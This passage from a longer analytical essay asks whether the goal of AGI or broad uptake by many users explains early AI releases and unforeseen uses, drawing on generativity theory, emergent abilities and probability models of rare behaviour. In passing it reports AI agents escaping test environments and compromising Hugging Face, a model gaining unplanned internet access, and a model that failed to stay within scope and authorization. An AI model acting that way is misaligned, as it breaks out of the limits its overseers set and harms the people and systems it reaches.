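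A company or government that needs money can still pursue AGI for some time without releasing anything to the public. AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars seeking general advances in AI, partly out of anxiety about Japan. Taxpayers funded it, so its researchers didn't need revenue from consumers. AI Now also cites a Wall Street Journal report of March 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, which is named for its goal, was already worth $30 billion. It had nothing on sale. OpenAI spends on a different scale, however, and perhaps only a mass product could support that.

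### Releasing in order to learn

Iterative deployment is a stated policy of releasing AI systems to prepare for AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains it most fully. The company expects AGI to bring serious risks and doesn't think anyone can work out in advance how to deal with them, since most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far. If a very powerful system arrived all at once, people might have only one chance to get it right. OpenAI therefore wants to release a series of weaker systems, see what goes wrong and correct it. This would also let the public and governments get used to AI and regulate it "while the stakes are relatively low".

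Altman traces OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment to GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 the company hesitated to release GPT-2's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because it was unsure how they would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", but says it led to the policy, which he considers one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out.

Under this policy, the company hopes to learn partly from unexpected uses. OpenAI also wants society to set "extremely wide bounds" on how people may use AI and to leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. It thinks more use of AI will generally do good, and wants to promote it. A company with these views will probably release models to more people, for more purposes, than one that regards each unplanned use as a defect.

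This reasoning depends on AGI, because without a far more dangerous system to prepare for, what OpenAI learns from an early release would only help it improve the product. Of the four suggested reasons, this is the one for which a company's own words most clearly support the view that aiming at AGI drives releases. The argument is also a serious one. If AGI is coming anyway, a world that has already dealt with several weaker systems is probably better prepared for it than one that hasn't.

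But the policy doesn't determine how early to release a model or how many people should have it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that turns up once in 10,000 conversations, a company needs about 30,000 conversations, which a few thousand invited users could supply in a week or two. OpenAI also aims to let society adjust, and that does require many users. This aim can conflict with finding faults, because people adjust to a system by coming to rely on it, and they may do so while it still has faults.

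OpenAI says it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious users or "accelerating an unsafe race". It gives no threshold for this, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has reached that point. They also can't easily tell whether the policy causes the releases or justifies them afterwards. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets Altman's restatement of the company's principles, which includes iterative deployment, as also justifying its business decisions. Makers of ordinary software, who aren't preparing for AGI, also release unfinished versions to learn from users.

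### A benefit large enough to excuse harm

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI writes that because "the upside of AGI is so great", it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing it forever. AI Now thinks this kind of reasoning is taken too far and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on it anyway. In his view, AGI has the best chance of solving the climate problem, so the data centres should go ahead.

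A large future benefit is not by itself a reason to hurry. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AGI would be worth 1,000 units, that each year of delay would lose 1% of that value, and that going a year faster would add a 2% chance of losing everything. Hurrying by a year would then gain 10 units and lose 20 on average. If AGI were worth a million units, hurrying would gain 10,000 and lose 20,000. Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion. Its racing laboratories turn down a month's delay that would lower the cumulative hazard, meaning the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Impatience for the benefits would justify turning down a reduction of only 0.0075, even if each laboratory ignored the danger to the others.

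A smaller harm, such as a lawsuit or a hundred people getting bad medical advice, is just as bad whether AGI is worth a thousand units or a million, so a valuable enough future will always outweigh it. This way of thinking therefore much more readily excuses the kind of harm that consumer products cause than the kind that AGI researchers fear most. It could well influence somebody deciding whether to postpone a launch by a month for more testing.

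There is not much evidence that aiming at AGI has made companies release sooner or more widely. OpenAI's sentence is about stopping forever, which is very different from deciding to skip a month of tests, and Schmidt was talking about data centres. Altman's principles favour caution, at least on paper. He writes that OpenAI should minimise "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones, and should start cautiously when uncertain and relax its restrictions as evidence comes in.

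### What insiders have said

Several former OpenAI insiders testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and his lawyers chose witnesses who would help his case. Still, some of them described specific events.

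Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. She didn't think that model was very dangerous, but wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

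This is fairly good evidence of haste, or at least of people going around a safety process, but much weaker evidence that the goal of AGI was responsible. Campbell said that she joined OpenAI for its mission, and that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. At the end of 2024 the company told her that it was dissolving her team, which worked on the risks of AGI, and she left. Natasha McCauley, a former board member, said she had been cautiously optimistic about a structure designed "to resist pressure from investors", as the Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. Musk went further and said that nobody hoping to profit from AI should control it, since there was no other way to stop it "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). In these accounts, commercial interests drew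 OpenAI away from a mission that should have made it careful.

The usual explanation for OpenAI's turn to business was its need for computing power, which its deals with Microsoft supplied. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial products required this computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman's testimony implies that the mission did need it. If he is right, much of the pressure to sell came from the ambition to build AGI, whereas if Campbell is right, OpenAI could have pursued its mission with far less of that pressure. Her view is hard to square with the charter, which commits the company to staying at the cutting edge, though a safety researcher might reasonably think the mission was always more about making AGI safe than about building it first.

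People who left the companies in 2026 have said more about the danger than about what causes it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). In October he and other former insiders told the New York City Council that it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control, and that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

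Three more workers say OpenAI fired them for being outspoken about safety. The company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Even if the workers are right, a company with no interest in AGI can also punish employees who raise concerns.

### Belief in AGI as a reason for caution

OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise makes sense only for people who take AGI seriously. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the promise concerns the last stage of AGI development, so it would not have delayed a chatbot. Altman left the promise out of the principles he published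 in April 2026, and Euronews took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the charter was still on the company's website in June.

OpenAI has also stopped work voluntarily. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now runs its frontier training without live internet access. A company can pause training one model while it continues to sell another, but OpenAI has also held back a release. In late September it scrapped the launch of a new model in its Astra series, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as Parks (2026)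 reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. Since OpenAI gave up this launch in the middle of a race, it does not always put speed first.

Outside pressure may explain some of this. In June 2026 Altman urged Congress to reject a requirement that models be approved before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July AI agents broke out of their testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By September the Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026). That month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations of models before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI wanted AGI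 just as much in June as in September, so the goal alone can't account for the change.

Other people who expect AGI have asked for the whole industry to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with backing from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning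 regulation that protects the leading companies.

Sacks may be right about the motive, but someone who sincerely believed that AGI would be both very valuable and dangerous would ask for much the same thing. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. A laboratory's leaders can therefore want a speed limit and keep racing until they get one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

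## The case that many and varied users are the main source of surprise

Racing, fundraising and learning from early releases are all reasons for a company to launch a system. The uptake explanation concerns what happens after launch, when people use the system for things its makers did not have in mind. Its main theory predates chatbots like ChatGPT. In *The Generative Internet* (2006), Jonathan Zittrain tried to explain why personal computers and the Internet had led to so much that their designers never planned. In *The Generative Pattern* (2008), a chapter of the book that followed, he calls the property they shared generativity and defines it as a system's capacity to produce "unanticipated change" through unfiltered contributions from a broad and varied public.

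### A computer with no particular purpose

Zittrain's favourite example is the Apple II, which Steve Jobs first exhibited in 1977. When its owners switched it on, it showed a blinking cursor and waited for instructions. They could write programs for it or load other people's. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), an essay drawn from the book, Zittrain writes that Jobs and Apple "had no clue how the machine would be used". One such program was VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, by the outside developer Dan Bricklin. Apple saw sales of the computer shoot up before it knew that VisiCalc was on the market, according to a passage of the book quoted in *Dr. Generative*, a review by the law professors James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm (2010).

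Apple sold a flexible machine to hobbyists, and they and others found uses for it, though Apple was not trying to build AGI. Someone who favours the uptake explanation would say AI companies have done the same with a more flexible machine and a much larger public.

Similarly, the Internet's designers provided a way to package and move data and made few assumptions about how it would be used. Other people could therefore add the Web, video streaming and wireless connections without asking anyone to change the basic design.

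### What makes a technology generative

Zittrain's 2006 article listed four properties that make a technology generative, and the book added a fifth, transferability. A chatbot has all five, though not always in the same way as a personal computer.

- Leverage is how much easier the technology makes a difficult job. A lever has it, and so does an alphabet. A chatbot can turn a tenant's angry notes into a formal complaint in a few seconds.
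- Adaptability is how easily people can extend the technology to new uses, especially ones that nobody expected when it was new. Zittrain thinks one could count the kinds of uses for an aeroplane on two hands. Nobody could do that for a chatbot.
- Ease of mastery is how quickly all sorts of people can learn to use and adapt it. The 2006 article cites an estimate of about 18 million amateur programmers worldwide. Anyone who can write a sentence can give a chatbot a new task, although it is much harder to tell whether the chatbot has done it well.
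- Accessibility depends on price, regulation and how much the maker keeps secret. Many chatbots are free to try, but the company can close a user's account and often keeps the model's weights to itself.
- Transferability is how easily one person's discovery reaches others. A programmer can copy a program to millions of machines, whereas the owner of an electronics kit has to rewire the next kit by hand. A chatbot user can post a useful prompt for other people to paste, though the same prompt may produce a different answer each time.

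Zittrain thinks that a serious lack of any one of these usually makes a technology much less generative. Lego is easy to master and quite adaptable, but it has so little leverage that it remains a toy. If he is right, a company could greatly increase the number of unexpected uses without improving its model, by offering it through a free chat window instead of a programming interface. The uptake explanation easily accounts for this, while a theory about the company's ultimate goal does little to explain it.

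He accepts that an appliance can be safer than a generative tool because its designers often anticipate how people will use and abuse it. He also counts viruses, spam and identity theft among the results of the personal computer's openness. But he wants to keep that openness and limit the damage, whereas Gebru would rather build products with a defined purpose.

Grimmelmann and Ohm admire the theory but object that Zittrain writes as if it were easy to tell which systems are generative. They write, "No technological system is perfectly generative at all levels, for all users, forever." Even the Apple II succeeded partly because it limited its owners. Many earlier personal computers came as a bag of parts that buyers could assemble as they liked. A fixed circuit board removes that freedom, but it makes a computer cheap and usable enough for far more people to experiment with the software.

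Something similar happens with language models. A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text in almost any style, but most people would struggle to get anything useful out of it. Training it to follow instructions narrows what it writes and makes it usable by nearly everyone. What a chatbot allows also varies by user. A programmer may be able to connect it to other software, while a child's account may block subjects that an adult's allows. The developer therefore makes many separate decisions about how much room to leave for surprises, and it can change most of them after launch.

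### Predictable on average, unpredictable in detail

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave an account of surprise specific to AI. They wrote the paper at Anthropic before ChatGPT came out, and their examples are models now long out of date, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

Developers measure a model's general performance by its loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text. Loss falls very regularly as developers increase model size, data and computing power together, so a company can calculate fairly precisely what an improvement will cost. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this predictability encourages companies to build large models, but that it remains hard to predict which specific abilities a model will have, what people will ask of it, and what it will produce in reply.

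They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had seen only the small versions would hardly have expected the largest to add so well.

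Later research has made such jumps look less mysterious. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of them come from how researchers score a task. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer has three digits and that the model's chance of getting one digit right doesn't depend on the others. The chance of getting the whole sum right is then the cube of the chance for one digit. If the chance for one digit rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the chance for the whole sum rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. The figures for the whole sum are very close to GPT-3's results, although the chance for one digit rises much less abruptly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly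 became smooth improvement.

Partial credit helps a developer who already knows which ability to watch for. It could have warned OpenAI that addition was coming, which would make the surprise unforeseen but predictable. But a developer can't keep partial scores for abilities that nobody has thought of, and users need fully correct answers, since a tax bill with one wrong digit is still wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, still finds that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

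An ability that appears suddenly would surprise even a developer with only one customer. Users matter more to another point made by Ganguli and colleagues, that some abilities stay hidden until somebody happens to ask for them.

Their example is AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. The model kept its other abilities, and players discovered that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

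Teams that build products on someone else's model still have this problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how such teams evaluate their products, reports that a general-purpose model can drift unexpectedly into abilities unrelated to the product. The teams typically can't retrain the model, so they rely on written instructions to keep it on topic. They also have to write their own test cases, because the established benchmarks don't fit their products.

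Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict if a defendant would commit another crime, a use they think nobody should adopt. A program called COMPAS already produced risk scores for this purpose in the United States. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which showed who had gone on to reoffend. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants, in the format an earlier study had used with human volunteers, and asked for predictions. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

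They also counted false positives, defendants who were predicted to reoffend but did not. With COMPAS, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.92 times the rate for white defendants. With the largest language model, it was 1.5 times as high when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 times as high when race was included. But the language model made fewer of these mistakes overall. Even with race included, it wrongly flagged 30% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% for COMPAS.

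Nobody had set out to build a language model that could do this, and Ganguli and colleagues suspect that such models have many other undiscovered skills that are harmful or biased. But this use was not very hard to foresee, because courts were already using COMPAS for the same purpose. A developer could have found it by listing the decisions about people that courts, banks and employers already make with the help of software.

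### Why the same answer can be safe or harmful

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that people usually can't say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it, and where. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might contain only a note that a project deadline is close and the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also send. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to, so its developer could only make sure it never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing emails at all.

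Schoolwork raises the same difficulty, since a chatbot asked to write an essay on the causes of the First World War lacks the information to determine whether the essay is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming email. They still think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, because developers profit from the good ones.

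Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also set aside cases where people rely on a flawed model for medical or legal advice, and accept that studying the model makes sense there. This second exception is large, because the user has good intentions and the fault is in the answer. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on the model useless, so they and Cullen disagree mostly about emphasis.

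Bengio and colleagues similarly say that the diversity of possible uses makes it "very difficult" to design tests that anticipate every way a system might fail. Because many sectors rely on the same few models, developers and regulators also struggle to keep track of all their uses. In one medical study they cite, models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

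*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people express what they need, interpret the answers and fit them into their own goals. People also connect a model to different tools, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new tools or instructions can change a system's abilities after its release. A company that has tested an assistant only on drafting emails knows little about what will happen when a customer lets it send them.

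The organisation that adopts a system may not notice the problem either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, explains that an AI-written document can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because the system has left out or overemphasised a piece of evidence. It argues that each deployment must therefore produce its own evidence of how the system performs, under the conditions in which people will work. A police force that follows this advice is testing the system for its own use, like the hospital that tests a general assistant for dictation.

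However, some harms that appear only after release come from the developer's choices rather than from users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. A fault like this may show up only in real conversations, but the developer causes it by choosing how the model should sound.

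### A customer the developer cannot see

A developer may not know how a customer used its model, even afterwards. On February 28, 2026, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role, if any, Anthropic's model Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had used an AI platform that ran Claude to help it strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Amodei called the school strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

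It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. The journalist Karen Hao said on the radio programme Science Friday that US officials had said AI was probably not to blame. Hao added that nobody knew and that it was still a legitimate possibility.

A general-purpose model makes this sort of ignorance more likely. A company that sold only a program for reading satellite images would know roughly what it had contributed to a military operation. A model like Claude could read images, summarise reports or rank targets, and a developer that can't see the customer's system has no way to tell which it did.

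But Anthropic had foreseen military use in general and accepted it within limits, even if it could not see this particular operation. It knew that the Pentagon was a customer and that lethal uses were under discussion. The day before the strike, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a dispute between the two over the military's potential use of lethal autonomous weapons. A defence official said that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked the company at a meeting in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), emails that a court later released show that the two sides were fighting over limits on use, not over access.

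Other developers have also chosen the military as a customer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records that The Intercept sued to obtain. They show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Anthropic could say much more about how one of America's adversaries had used Claude. In September it announced that it had disrupted an account linked to Iran, whose users had gathered public information about US naval forces and drawn up recommendations for attacking them. According to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), they had compiled "targeting handbooks" and written software with Claude's help to track naval positions. Anthropic could not say whether Iran had used any of this in an operation. Anthropic probably knew more in this case because a developer can inspect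 what people do on its own service but sees much less of what happens on a classified military system. If so, a developer that agrees to supply such a system accepts that it will know less about how people use its model.

The customer also has some power over these terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. A developer that insists on limits can lose a large customer, whether or not it wants to build AGI.

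### Who decides what users can do

Users can surprise a developer only in ways that the system allows. Even a hundred million daily users could not get AlphaFold to write a cover letter. Zittrain himself stresses in his 2006 article that the Internet and the personal computer "need not have been configured" to let outsiders contribute so freely. Thirty years after the Apple II, Jobs introduced the iPhone with the opposite policy. "We define everything that is on the phone," he said, and at first buyers could not add programs to it. The iPhone soon had many and varied users, so the number and variety of users can't explain surprise on their own.

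The developer of a chatbot decides how broad to make the model, who may use it, what it refuses to do and whether customers may connect it to other software. Apple could not remove VisiCalc from its customers' Apple IIs, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the model overnight for everyone. Zittrain calls devices like the later iPhone, for which outsiders can write programs only with the maker's approval, "contingently generative". Most leading chatbots fit that description fairly well, while models that people can download and run are closer to the Apple II. If a company knows about a harmful use of its chatbot and could block it but doesn't, the variety of its users is no longer a good explanation for what happens next.

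The Apple II is also an imperfect precedent because VisiCalc reached its users through a separate developer, Bricklin, who decided what the program was for and could test it before anyone relied on it. A chatbot user can think of a task and act on the result within a minute, without a developer checking that use first.

Defenders of the uptake explanation can agree that developers make all these choices but argue that none of them requires the goal of AGI. Apple, for example, built an open-ended machine because hobbyists would buy one. Defenders can also argue that a company that blocked every unplanned use would lose the good ones too, and that customers don't want such restricted products. Little more than a year after Jobs introduced the iPhone, Apple was preparing to let outsiders write programs for it, and by 2010 people had downloaded these programs three billion times.

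This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a company with grand ambitions would sell a product with unpredictable uses. It is a weaker defense of any particular release. Apple opened the iPhone to outside programs through a store where it could reject them, which was a middle course between allowing everything and allowing nothing. The reply also doesn't explain why AI developers want such broad models. If they want breadth because they are aiming at AGI, then that goal is part of the reason the surprising uses exist, even though users are the ones who find them.

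Users' contribution to surprise is easiest to see when the model stays much the same and the audience changes. A bored teenager who finds Muse Spark in a WhatsApp group chat will ask it for things that would never occur to a business partner with a private preview. Meta decided to give both groups access, but it could not control what they would think to ask.

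## How the number of users and the range of the system combine

Simple probability shows how much difference an audience makes. Take one possible use of a chatbot, and let p be the chance that any one user hits on it. A single user misses it with probability 1 − p. Two users who think independently both miss it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N such users all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

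1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in ten million. A company that tests the chatbot on 10,000 users then has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this use. OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Among that many people, at least one would almost certainly find the use, and on average about 120 would.

The same arithmetic applies to rare faults in a model's answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events "completely unobserved during development are likely to become prominent in deployment".

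### Testers who think alike

The formula holds only if people make discoveries independently and testers are as likely as everyone else to make them, and neither is usually true of a company's testers.

Suppose one user in 20 looks after a relative with dementia, and one in 50 of these carers would ask a chatbot to write messages in the voice of the relative's late husband to persuade her to eat. One user in 1,000 would then try this. If the company drew 10,000 testers at random from its future users, about ten would try it, and the chance that nobody did would be roughly one in 22,000. But if the testers were volunteers from technology firms, mostly in their twenties, they might include hardly any carers, and the company could easily miss a use that more than a million of its eventual customers would think of.

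Even a test with the right mix of people can fail if the testers tend to think of the same things. Suppose the 10,000 testers work in 100 offices, and in each office either everybody thinks of the carers' request or nobody does. The company then has 100 independent chances to see the request instead of 10,000, and the probability of seeing it falls from near certainty to about 10%.

A product's first customers are also an unreliable sample of its later ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and countries, "beyond early adopters". Users with typically feminine names had become about as numerous as those with typically masculine names only in 2025, and their share was still rising.

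### How many uses there are to find

The range of the system determines how many uses are waiting for someone to find them. If each request has probability p_i of being for use number i, that use has turned up after N requests with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. Adding this up over every possible use gives the number of different uses that a developer should expect to have seen:

Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

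One hypothetical product is a narrow tool with 20 equally common uses. Another is a general system with a million possible uses that follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common use is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. The general system's most common use then accounts for about 7% of requests, and its rarest for about one request in 14 million.

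| Requests so far | Uses seen, narrow tool | Uses seen, general system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9 | about 85 |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 700 |
| 1 million | 20 | about 217,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 1 million |

After 100 requests, the maker of the narrow tool has seen practically everything users ask for. After 1,000 requests to the general system, the next request still has about a 62% chance of being for something new, and after a million the chance is about 15%.

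This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the list of uses never changes, that each request is independent of the others, and that everyone agrees on how to count uses. In reality, people copy one another, which spreads a known use faster but leaves fewer requests that explore new ones. New events, such as the invention of a card game, keep adding to the list. There is also no agreed way to decide whether a poem for a retirement party and a poem for a birthday are one use or two. Finally, the calculation counts harmless uses along with harmful ones, and most of the 217,000 would presumably be harmless.

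The contrast still holds under some other assumptions, however. If the narrow tool's 20 uses also followed a Zipf distribution, about 18 would turn up in the first 100 requests and all 20 in the first 1,000. If the general system's million uses were all equally common, the developer would see even more of them, about 632,000 in a million requests.

### Why "which one is the source?" can be a bad question

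When the number of requests grows from 1,000 to a million, the narrow tool produces no new surprises, while the general system produces about 300 times as many as before. The effect of adding users therefore depends on the range of the system, and range matters more as the number of users grows. In this sense the two multiply each other, so neither alone is the source of surprise.

Even in this very simple model, whether a company's halving the number of requests or the range of possible uses has the larger effect depends on how many requests there are to begin with. At a million requests to the general system, halving the requests cuts the number of uses seen by about 39%, from 217,000 to 132,000, while removing the rarer half of the possible uses cuts it by only about 19%. At a billion requests, halving the requests changes nothing, because people still find every possible use, but removing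 half of the possible uses halves the number seen.

The model also provides no evidence for the goal explanation over the commercial one, because the arithmetic is the same whether the company made the system broad to pursue AGI or because broad systems sell.

The effects of range and uptake are also hard to separate because the two tend to rise together. A chatbot that can help with both homework and a tax return attracts more people than one that can help only with homework. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, and that its users are becoming more global and more diverse. If surprises increased over that period, a researcher couldn't easily tell how much each change had contributed.

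### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Tests are much smaller than deployments, so a developer might try to extrapolate from one to the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study carried out mostly at Anthropic, presents a method for doing this. The method relies on the variation in a language model's answers to the same query. A query that the model refuses at first might get dangerous instructions on the five-hundredth attempt. The paper calls the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's "elicitation probability".

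A test that asks each query once records only whether the model misbehaved. Measuring the probability of misbehavior on each query shows how close the model came, even if it never misbehaved. Jones and colleagues look at how quickly the risk climbs among the ten riskiest queries in the test, and assume it keeps climbing the same way among the rarer and riskier queries that a larger deployment would bring.

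Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each produce a forbidden answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the single riskiest query does so once in 100. Between the riskiest 1% and the riskiest 0.1%, the risk rises from 10^−4 to 10^−2, so the exponent halves. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce a forbidden answer once in ten attempts (10^−1), and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in three (10^−0.5). Yet a tester who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would quite likely have seen no forbidden answers.

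Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries that another model had written. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across a wider range of test sizes. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they reassure the developer.

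For most of these forecasts they measured the chance of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than collecting and checking whole answers. In a smaller experiment they sampled whole answers, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs in areas like sales and medicine, to test for a different kind of behaviour, such as choosing the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, although a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

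The study also shows that a deployment can be risky even if no single query is especially risky. The earlier formula can be extended to give each query its own probability. If queries 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). If each of a million queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad answer, there will almost certainly be at least one bad answer, and on average there will be ten. A developer who tried any one of those queries 100 times would probably conclude that it was safe.

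The extrapolation reached deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. A leading chatbot's traffic is millions of times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but checking this would have meant generating millions to billions of queries. They also assumed that deployment queries would be of the same kind as test queries. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, and that users may take it into new settings as its abilities improve.

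The more serious limit for unanticipated uses is that someone has to name the behaviour in advance, as with ordinary tests. A developer who has never thought of the dementia carers can't measure how often the chatbot's messages from a dead husband upset the patient. The method can therefore help developers predict how often a behaviour they have named will happen, but it doesn't help them foresee other behaviours.

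Researchers have since improved this kind of forecast without removing that limit. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) made the measurement more efficient by repeatedly shifting effort to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, but the researcher must still specify the failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small test better forecasts their worst results in a large deployment.

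### What the records show

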